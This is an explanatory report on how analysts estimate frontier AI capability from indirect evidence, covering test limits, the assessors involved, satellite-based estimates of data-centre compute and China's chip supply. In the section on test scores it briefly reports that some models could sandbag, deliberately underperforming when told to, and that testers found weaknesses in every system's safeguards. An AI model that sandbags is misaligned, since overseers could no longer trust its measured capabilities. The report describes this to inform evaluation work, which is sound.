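# Estimating frontier AI capabilities from indirect evidence when assessors disagree

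## What is being estimated, by whom, and why tests are not enough

Frontier AI assessment is the practice of judging what the most advanced artificial intelligence systems can do. Governments rely on these judgements when they set export controls, plan defence spending or write safety rules, and companies and investors also use them. The best method is a direct test, a controlled trial that runs the system on chosen tasks and scores the results. Often, outsiders can run only part of such a test or none of it. They must then rely on indirect evidence, which is any observation other than a controlled test, such as the buildings that house a system, the chips inside them, the price its maker charges, the incidents it causes and the uses people find for it. An assessor is any body that publishes or reports an estimate, including intelligence agencies, research groups and the company that built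 the system. Assessors frequently disagree about the same system.

### Capability and what gets confused with it

Capability means what a system can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the rate at which models, working alone, completed software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. The best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. Others could check this claim because it specifies the task, the condition and the success rate.

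People often use four other things in place of capability because they are easier to count or quote: compute, size, adoption and intent. Compute is the amount of calculation used, or available, to train or run a system. For a training run, it is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Two developers can each use $10^{26}$ FLOP and end up with models of quite different quality because their data and methods differ. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model. A model with a trillion parameters can do worse at mathematics than a newer one with a tenth as many. Adoption is how widely people use the technology. The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, reports that Stanford's AI Index puts adoption at 28% in the United States and 61% in Singapore, but this does not mean that Singapore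 builds better models. Intent is what a government or developer aims to achieve. Beijing aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it could have the same aim even if its laboratories were ten years behind.

Official documents tend to mix these. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), in its March *Annual Threat Assessment*, calls China "the most capable competitor in the AI space", says in the same sentence that China aims to displace the United States by 2030, and then describes Chinese adoption at scale and the talent, data and government money behind it. Only the opening words concern what Chinese systems can do, and the document gives no figure, task or method to support them. The agencies are willing to publish numbers on other subjects. The same document puts al-Qa'ida's membership at between 15,000 and 28,000 and projects that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland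 will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

### The chain from site to use

An indirect estimate usually follows a chain: a site draws power, the power runs chips, the chips carry out a training run, the run produces a model, tests measure the model's capability, and somebody uses the model in the world. Each step needs an assumption, and a small calculation with round figures gives a rough sense of how quickly the assumptions add up.

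Suppose an analyst has worked out, from satellite images and permits, that a data centre has 100 megawatts of IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment itself draws, without cooling and other overheads. An Nvidia H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts once one counts its share of the servers and the network, so the site could run about 70,000 of them. (Real sites mix chips. Analysts convert the mixture into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic.) The compute of a training run is then

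$$C = N \times f \times p \times u \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $f$ the share of them that worked on this run, $p$ the peak speed of one chip (about $10^{15}$ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training), $u$ the fraction of that peak which the run achieved, and $t$ its length in seconds. If half the chips worked for 60 days at 30% of peak, $C$ is about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If all of them worked for 120 days at 50%, it is about $3.6 \times 10^{26}$. The second figure is almost seven times the first, although the analyst got the building exactly right.

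| Link | What an outsider can see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Buildings, cooling plant, planning records | Who uses the halls, and for what |
| Power | Substations, grid connections, generators | The actual draw at a given time |
| Chips | Makers' sales, trade records | Smuggled, stored or idle stock |
| Training run | Almost nothing, unless the developer reports it | Chips, duration, data, methods |
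| Model | Answers, speed and price, if the maker offers it to customers; the parameters too, if the maker publishes them | The size of closed models; the existence of unreleased ones |
| Measured capability | Published scores | Unpublished tests and their set-ups |
| Use in the world | Products, incidents, weapons in combat | How much the AI contributed and how much its operators did |

An assessor can reason forward from a building or backward from an incident. Both are fairly visible, but hardly anyone outside the developer has observed the training run that connects them. A developer can also gain capability without the original training compute through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A reliable ceiling on a country's chips is therefore a ceiling on its compute, but not on what its models can do.

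### Where a direct test is missing or partial

The difficulty is comparatively mild for closed models. The maker sells access and discloses little else, so anyone with an account can score the model's answers but can only guess at its size and training. The maker can also change the model between tests, as the UK AI Security Institute warns. The institute adds that it has sometimes had access before release, or with safeguards that differ from those on the public version. Two assessors who name the same model may therefore have tested different versions of it.

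The frontier means the most capable systems that exist at a given date, and a claim about it should make clear whether it includes systems that a developer has built but not released. Unreleased models are harder to assess because outsiders see them only by invitation. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to government evaluations before release. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is NIST's testing arm. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in August 2024, which the center has since renegotiated, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can still withhold a model from testing.

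American testers have run several Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters are public so anyone can run them. Their estimates of the capability lag, the time between a leading model's release and the release of a rival that performs as well, conflict. The Cipher Brief collects estimates of three to six months and of about seven months, while NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports a lag of about eight months for one model. These estimates don't cover models that China has not released. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that such models exist and that the actual gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". He is probably right on both counts. Unreleased Chinese models could only make the gap smaller. It would be larger only if American developers were holding back stronger models, or if public scores overstated the Chinese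 models' abilities.

Outsiders cannot test military systems at all, and a test of the underlying model might not settle much. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, argued in The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster, has the operational data and connects them to command systems. The same article notes that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so they cannot go into weapons or sensors in the field. A benchmark score would not reflect that limit. Outsiders have to rely instead on reports of use, which often give little detail. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026), the intelligence director, told the Senate that AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts, but she named no system and did not say how well any of them had worked.

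### Why a test score is usually a floor

Even an assessor with full access learns less from a failure than from a success. A model that completes a task in a fair trial can do the task, but if it fails, it may be incapable or the tester may have asked badly. A success therefore shows that the model's capability is at least at a certain level (a lower bound). It is much harder to show that the capability does not exceed a certain level (an upper bound).

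Let $s(e)$ be a model's success rate under set-up $e$, which fixes the prompt, the tools, the amount of text the model may generate and any extra training. The highest success rate a determined user could get from the model is $\max_e s(e)$. A tester tries one or a few set-ups and reports a score, $s(e_0)$, that cannot exceed this maximum. The score may be accurate for set-up $e_0$, but it tends to underestimate the model's ceiling.

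How low depends a good deal on the tools. The UK AI Security Institute compared results on SWE-bench, a public set of real software problems, for the strongest models in a minimal wrapper and for the strongest models in the best available scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools and break a task into steps. In late 2024 the scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, new models in the plain wrapper had not even matched the previous generation's best scaffolded system. A tester with only the plain wrapper would have rated the new model below what users of the old one already had. (The institute sees signs that the two are converging, and is unsure why.)

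Test results also depend on the prompt, and no single prompt is best for everything. In the institute's persuasion research, telling models to flood a conversation with facts made them more persuasive but less accurate. The token budget, the amount of text a model may produce while it works, also matters because a model that reasons in steps may run out before it reaches the answer. A model may also refuse to answer. If it refuses a question about a dangerous chemical, the test counts this as a failure, but a user who gets past the safeguards can still obtain the knowledge. The institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. The American agreements try to deal with this problem by letting developers hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

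The institute says it may be underestimating the ceiling of models' capabilities, because it often has no access to fine-tuning (further training on a chosen task), does not use the maximum token budget and does not always build custom scaffolds. It runs each task ten times and computes the standard error across tasks, so its error bars reflect chance variation within one set-up but not how much higher a model might score with a better one. Models may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The institute found that some models could do this when told to, but had no evidence that any model released up to October 2025 had done so unprompted.

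Scores can also be too high. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests, told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they do well on familiar questions without having the general skill. His company has an interest in saying so, but held-out benchmarks are a sound remedy. Their makers keep the test tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, as Scale does with its 600 chemistry questions. Careless scoring can also inflate results. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor pointed out to the Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, that checking only whether an AI agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake made along the way. A score is a lower bound only if the successes behind it are genuine, and even then it bounds only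 performance in the test. Cost, delay and unsuitable surroundings can make a system less useful in practice than its score suggests.

### The assessors

CAISI has the widest public remit of the American bodies. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits a presidential order to drop the term "artificial intelligence", described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes unclassified evaluations of American and adversary systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards, which gives it a stake in how the systems compare. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press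 reported that it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and, according to two unnamed former officials, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Later that November, however, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comment on a draft document.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, some before release. In its trends report, AISI does not name the models and withholds the methods for its most dangerous tests, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work.

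American intelligence agencies presumably have information that nobody else on this list has. They publish their conclusions without the evidence and, according to the threat assessment, offer policymakers more information only "in a classified setting". They are also rating the rivals of the government they write for.

Epoch AI is a research institute that works largely from public material on training runs, chips, data centres and benchmark scores. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests models directly and reports capability as the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Neither can compel a developer to disclose anything. The Associated Press notes that large developers can limit independent evaluators' access or not use them at all. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to stay on good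 terms with the developer.

Some commercial analysts, such as Artificial Analysis, run released models through a fixed set of benchmarks and publish an index. Others sell estimates of chip shipments and construction. Customers of both want timely figures for every model or site, even when the evidence is poor.

Developers know the most about their models because they have the training records, the unreleased models and the failed experiments. They also have the most to gain or lose from an estimate, and can have reason to want it either high or low. High scores help sell a model, but a high score on weapon-building tasks may bring restrictions.

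Anyone who has to act on these bodies' estimates faces three questions. The first is what each kind of evidence, from a cooling plant to a price list, can support. The second is how the work compares with the older practice of judging weapons from radar, telemetry (the measurements a missile transmits in flight) and siting analysis, which infers the purpose and capabilities of a weapon or facility from where and how it is placed. The third is when disagreement between assessors makes an estimate unusable. This is easier to judge when each assessor gives a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, because if two intervals for the same quantity do not overlap, at least one of them does not contain the true value.

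## From satellite images to computing capacity

An outsider who wants to know how many chips a data centre holds usually starts with its cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, and the machines that remove it are large and mostly outdoors, where a satellite can photograph them. From their type and number, an analyst can estimate how much heat the building is designed to shed, then how much power its computers draw, and then how many chips that power could run. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute fills its database of AI data centres, is the most detailed public account of this calculation. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite pictures in its model, but sells the results to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

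### Finding and recognising a site

Epoch AI mostly learns of sites from news reports, company announcements, social media and other people's databases. These give a name and a rough location, and an analyst then searches images of the area. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

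A data hall looks much like a warehouse from above. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, standing beside the building or on its roof. The generators, usually diesel, form a row along the walls, sometimes with exhaust stacks. The substation connects the site to the grid, and in the United States it looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a big building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

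Most of these rules come from American sites and are less reliable elsewhere. In China a plain rectangular building often covers the substation, and in the United Arab Emirates operators may put it indoors because of the heat. A substation next door may also serve an unrelated factory. Architecture can mislead too. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) describes Huawei's largest data centre, in Guizhou province, as a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower and an arched bridge. The clue to its purpose was a low, permanent hum, which images can't capture.

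### From fans to megawatts

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, are sharp enough to show when land was cleared. Counting cooling fans requires about 30 centimetres per pixel, and Epoch AI has to buy those images. The analyst must then identify the type of cooling equipment. An air-cooled chiller blows air over coils of refrigerant and has many small fans. Each chiller at OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 24. A cooling tower sheds heat by evaporating water and has a few very large fans.

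Epoch AI fitted separate statistical models for chillers and towers, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They predict the capacity of one unit from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area the unit takes up. The IT power of the building is then

$$P_{IT} = \frac{n \times q}{k}$$

where $n$ is the number of cooling units, $q$ the capacity of each in megawatts of heat, and $k$ the "cooling overhead". The overhead is needed because the power supplies and lights also give off heat, so the cooling has to handle somewhat more than the computers produce. Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness, the ratio of the whole facility's power to that of its computers) gives total facility power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for another value.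 By its own account, cooling capacity should lie somewhere between IT power and facility power, so $k$ should lie between 1 and the PUE.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW a tower. A permit document gives the capacity of the same towers in another unit, 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Under the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons a minute make one cooling-tower ton, and one ton is 4,396 watts of heat, so

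$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396\ \text{W} \approx 211.7\ \text{MW}$$

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which is remarkable for a method that starts by counting fans in a photograph.

But 210.5 MW is the cooling capacity, and the building's IT power is far lower. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site's entry in the database, lists 79 MW per building. The cooling capacity is about 2.7 times that figure, whereas a PUE of 1.2 would allow a ratio of 1.2 at most. The entry doesn't explain the gap, but Google may have installed spare towers or sized them generously for hot days. The permit confirms only that the model can estimate a tower's capacity from its fans. It does not test the next step, from cooling capacity to computing power.

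### How wrong the power figure can be

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on operating conditions. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. In other cases it compared the predictions with a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and they came to between 77% and 118% of that value. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the reference data after initially finding larger errors. Epoch AI claims more broadly that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means an 80% chance that the actual value is between about 71 and 140 MW.

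The worst errors come from misidentifying the cooling equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The machines turned out to be air-cooled condensers. A mistake that only doubled the figure could easily have gone unnoticed.

The best protection against error is to have several sources for the same site. Epoch AI has six for Abilene, some reporting power capacity directly and others based on its own cooling and chip models. They put total facility power at 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy figure. With a peak PUE of 1.4, that would leave about 105 MW for the computers. An analyst who confused facility power with computer power would therefore be off by a factor of 1.4, which is about the ratio between the highest and lowest of the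 six estimates.

Air-quality permits are useful here because they list a site's diesel generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand. American operators normally need these permits because the generators pollute. Sometimes, and increasingly at the largest AI sites, the generators' capacity is much lower than peak demand, so counting them would underestimate it.

A Federation of American Scientists report offers a looser check from xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where Epoch AI's calculations range from about 200 to 500 MW and the published figure is 300 MW. The report, whose author had worked on Epoch AI's project, counts this as agreement, but the range is so wide that it would also have agreed with a 450 MW site. The satellite image was most useful once a document had fixed the scale, which allowed a simpler and more accurate inference. The local utility had labelled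 one substation as 150 MW on a satellite picture. A third substation nearby was about the same size, so it could probably also supply about 150 MW, and the utility later announced an additional 150 MW for the site.

### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

To get from power to chips, Epoch AI divides by the power that each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment need:

$$N = \frac{P_{IT}}{w \times s \times o}$$

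Here $w$ is the rated power of one chip, $s$ scales it up to include the rest of the server (ordinary processors, memory and networking), and $o$, set at 1.14, covers the other IT equipment in the building. For chips from makers other than Nvidia the institute uses a combined value of 1.74 for $s \times o$. It then converts the chips into H100-equivalents:

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{N \times p_8}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

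where $p_8$ is the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations a second and the denominator is the same figure for an H100. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice as much, because it counts a shortcut called sparsity that, as far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs do not use.

These formulas depend on which chip is in the building, which satellite images do not show. Occasionally the company has disclosed it. Otherwise Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner is likely to have had at the time, allowing three months between sale and deployment. This method gives a mix of two generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for a Google building operating in early 2026, and Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft building running by the second quarter of 2025. Some of the ownership figures themselves come from analysing data centres, so Epoch AI tries to avoid circular reasoning by using only the parts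 that do not.

At Omaha, the capacity estimate depends more on the assumed chips than on everything the satellite recorded. Each building has 79 MW of IT power. Epoch AI counts the first, in operation since April 2024, as 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second as 48,000, and the third, which it believes opened around the end of June 2026, as 111,000. It projects 304,000 and 401,000 for two more buildings, which it expects in 2028 because Google has cleared enough land for them. The last figure is ten times the first for the same power, entirely because of the chips Epoch AI expects Google to install.

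The database also gives a cost for every site, such as $9.0 billion for Omaha, but these figures add no evidence beyond the power estimates. Epoch AI calculates them by multiplying IT power by a fixed $38 billion per gigawatt, regardless of which chips a site uses, so any error in the power estimate carries over to the cost estimate.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The method is harder to apply to a foreign site with fewer public documents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, covers a campus in Inner Mongolia where land clearing began in October 2023. Epoch AI sets aside one of the campus's three zones because its cooling capacity is too low to suggest AI work. For the other two, it has to judge building by building whether the computers are running yet.

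Epoch AI began counting Building 1 in June 2025, when it looked structurally complete and some of its cooling fans showed coloured smears. Turning blades leave these smears because many satellites record colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026, condensed water vapour was visible above some of Building 1's towers. Building 4 also had towers, but there was no vapour above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch AI left it out. It added Building 4 in May because the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Adding Building 5 in August brought the campus to 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

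Some signs are stronger evidence than others. The Federation of American Scientists gives vehicles little weight because they show only that staff are on site. Vapour depends on the weather, but vapour over one building and not another in the same image is reasonable evidence. A turning fan shows that a machine is on, but not how much heat it is removing.

None of this shows how full the halls are, so Epoch AI scales the capacity down to 76%, the reported rate of rack occupancy in the wider Horinger New Area. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate the campus's IT capacity for AI at up to 286 MW, while the database gives a projected 216 MW for when a fourth building opens in December 2026. The occupancy adjustment probably explains the difference, since 76% of 286 is 217. But the rate is a district-wide average, so Huawei's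 own halls could be fuller or emptier.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the institute checked the 286 MW figure against a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. The figure falls between the two, but they are 74 MW apart.

Company announcements would be a poor substitute for satellite monitoring. In October 2024 the Emirati firm Khazna said that a 100 MW data centre in Ajman would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete. The Federation found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image taken on 3 April, and that the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The same update gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase, which the Federation considers much more realistic.

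### How much rests on the assumed chip

Dividing computing capacity by power gives about 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Horinger and about 840 at Omaha. Omaha has about 2.5 times the computing capacity of Horinger but only 1.4 times the power. The remaining factor of nearly 1.8 comes from differences between the chips that Epoch AI assigns to each site.

| Site or building | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
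|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, whole site | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Omaha, Building 1 (2024) | 79 | 40,000 | 506 |
| Omaha, Building 3 (2026) | 79 | 111,000 | 1,405 |
| Huawei Horinger, whole site | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Horinger, Building 6 (projected for 2028) | 135 | 37,000 | 274 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 557 |

The assumption for Horinger is reasonable. It is a Huawei site, and Epoch AI assumes it holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, according to Xataka. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts a 910C at a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, and Xataka cites the same firm's estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of power as Huawei's. If the halls held H100s instead, at 1.4 kilowatts each, 170 MW would run about 121,000 of them. The campus would then have about 50%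 more computing capacity, but the satellite images would look the same.

The table contains two oddities. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another site in Inner Mongolia, for which the institute also assumes the 910C, but its estimate of computing per megawatt is 17% higher than for Horinger. Horinger has some older chips, but probably too few to explain the difference. The projected Building 6 at Horinger has the lowest ratio of all, although it is supposed to receive a newer chip, the Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI calculates the chip count by scaling the building's reported capacity of 100,000 accelerator cards by the same 76%, and the result may not fit the power figure.

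A rough calculation shows where better information would help. Suppose that the power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth four times in five, as Epoch AI claims, and that the chip assumption is within a factor of 2 equally often (the 2 is only an illustration). If the two errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the combined factor is

$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 1.4)^2 + (\ln 2)^2} \approx 2.2$$

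Knowing the exact power would reduce this only to 2, while knowing the exact chip would reduce it to 1.4. A leaked invoice identifying the chip could therefore narrow the estimate more than a year of sharper satellite images.

Some conclusions hold despite errors of this size. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at roughly 7% of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that they rank as the world's largest AI data centre. If Horinger's true capacity were twice their estimate, the share would still be only 14%. It is less certain that Omaha has more computing capacity than Horinger. If Google filled Building 3 with the same chips as Building 2, Omaha's total would fall from 199,000 to 136,000. Errors of a factor of 1.4 in the estimated power of each site, in opposite directions, could then reverse the order.

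Even a correct count of H100-equivalents measures only peak arithmetic performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same measure and warns that memory bandwidth, memory capacity and software also determine what a chip is good for. Two sites with equal counts may therefore train the same model at quite different speeds.

### What the pictures leave out

Data centre owners often rent out their sites. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. Epoch AI says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips at Ulanqab, and it marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative. When assessors add up sites like these to estimate one developer's compute, each wrong guess about who uses a site introduces an error into the total.

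It is equally hard to see what the chips are used for, since a hall training a new model has the same cooling towers as one answering customers' questions. According to Huawei documents cited by Cottier and Bye, Horinger has servers designed mainly for large models, but for both training and running them. A single training run also may not be able to use a site's total capacity, because Epoch AI counts buildings less than about ten kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. The imagery therefore supports an estimate of how many chips a site could hold, but not of how much compute went into a given model.

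In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are difficult to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists, which recounts their argument, replies that imagery is still useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. The errors at Omaha and Horinger are consistent with both positions. In images taken before a building's roof goes on, the foundations sometimes show where the rows of racks will stand, so old images may be more informative than new ones.

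The cooling method does not work at some sites. The standard Amazon Web Services building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not currently cover this design, though Epoch expects the design to become less viable as chips get hotter. Sites below 100 MW are also easy to miss, and there are many of them.

Epoch AI's coverage has grown quickly. Its database started with 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of the total, according to *AI data centers*, and by 6 November the share was 45%. The 90% interval around the latest figure runs from 30% to 78%, so the compute outside the database could be anywhere from 22% to 70% of the total. The world total comes from estimates of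 chip sales. The sites in the database are mostly large, American and recent, so doubling their capacity would not give a reliable estimate for the world.

### Concealed sites

Most of the missing compute is presumably in ordinary buildings that no one has examined yet, but a government or company could also hide a data centre deliberately. Epoch AI argued in its 2025 announcement that massive chillers are hard to hide. That is true of a large site built in the usual way, because it has to release its heat somewhere. An operator willing to pay more could pass the heat into a river, put the cooling equipment inside an existing factory, or spread the chips over many places. A stock of 100,000 H100s needs about 140 MW, or 7 MW per site if divided among twenty sites. That is far too little to stand out, although training one model across all of them would be slower and harder.

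The usual way of finding sites works poorly for a secret project, because it starts from news, permits and rumours, which such a project would try to avoid producing. The Federation of American Scientists does not think ordinary imagery is well suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic to identify unless their location is already known. Cloud cover and the price of recent high-resolution images, hundreds to thousands of dollars each, make searching without a known location even harder.

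Thermal imagery is the most promising addition because it registers heat directly. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal pictures from drones to tell when a site has started up. A foreign analyst is unlikely to be able to fly a drone over Inner Mongolia, but satellites could take thermal pictures instead. The company SatVu launched HotSat-2 on 30 March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. At that scale one of Omaha's 5.5-metre fans is less than two pixels wide, so the pictures could show that a hall or a bank of towers is warm but would be too coarse for counting the small fans on a chiller. They might also show whether a known site is running, which the Horinger analysts had to infer from smears and vapour. Evaporative towers would probably look fainter than expected for their power, since much of their heat leaves in the water vapour. The Federation lists thermal imaging of data centres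 as a subject for future research, along with radar satellites and sensors that record many more wavelengths.

Software that searched whole countries for data centres would help most against concealment, but the Federation regards it as still mainly conceptual. It would need many training images and a way to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. The known sites that could supply those images are the ones whose owners did not try to hide them.

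## From chip supply to a country's total compute

Satellite surveys find only some of a country's data centres. An analyst who wants a national total therefore usually counts chips as they enter the supply, wherever they end up. The sum is

$$C = L + D + S + R - X$$

where $L$ stands for legally imported chips, $D$ for domestic production, $S$ for smuggled chips, $R$ for chips that the country's companies rent abroad, and $X$ for chips that have broken or gone out of use. The analyst converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents before adding anything up.

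ChinaTalk did this calculation for China's chips acquired through roughly the end of 2025 and estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about a seventh of the world total, which ChinaTalk assumes is 20 million.

| Term | Main evidence | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | Chip makers' accounts, export licences | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
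| Domestic production | Company reports, factory capacity, yield, memory supply | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | Court cases, press investigations | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Rented capacity | Tenders, reports of foreign clusters | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Retirements | Very little | Not counted | |

Ignoring chip retirements has probably had little effect on the estimate so far. The oldest chips counted for China, Nvidia's A100s and A800s, come to about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the total would fall by less than 4% even if all of them had failed.

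Rented capacity matters much more. Including it changes the total from the chips China holds, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, to the chips Chinese companies can use, 2.8 million. A chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia from Oracle, an American company, could count toward either country's total, so anyone comparing the two countries has to avoid counting it twice.

### Legal imports

Nvidia's accounts are the best evidence in the whole sum. The company sold China a weakened chip, the H20, from early 2024 until Washington banned it in April 2025, and Epoch AI puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue in that period at about 13%. Dividing revenue by price gives a number of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) values China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion, and ChinaTalk counts 1,495,352 of the chips, which implies a price of about $12,000 each. (The seven digits come from a model.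 Nobody has counted the chips.)

In 2026 this term became harder to estimate, because the US began to allow sales of the much stronger H200 and the numbers shrank at every stage between application and delivery. Companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million H200s and similar AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That total was close to a March forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, whose *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new rule could permit up to a million.

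Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that only a very small number of H200s had actually been delivered, as the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定*. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation, then stopped shipping them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. China had accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the previous quarter, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026), so the total for both quarters is probably around 100,000 chips.

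However, Financial Express also cites Reuters as saying that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At the same price, they would be worth $18 billion, more than five times what Nvidia seems to have earned from these sales. Nvidia may not have booked the revenue yet, or the count may be wrong. Legal imports for 2026 could therefore be from 0.1 to 0.7 million H100-equivalents, depending on whether those chips exist and cross the border.

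The Substrate forecast that China would acquire compute equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with about 60% coming from legal H200s. At roughly 2.5 H200s to one B300, the legal H200s would number about 480,000. Unless the Hong Kong stock gets through, the forecast was several times too high, and accurately predicting American licences would not have prevented the error.

### How many Ascends Huawei makes

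Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips, and estimates of its output for the same year have differed by a factor of four. Its Ascend 910C combines two logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which feeds them data. The part that runs out first limits production:

$$D = y \times \min\left(\frac{d}{2}, \frac{m}{8}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of working dies, $m$ the number of memory stacks and $y$ the packaging yield, the share of assembled chips that work.

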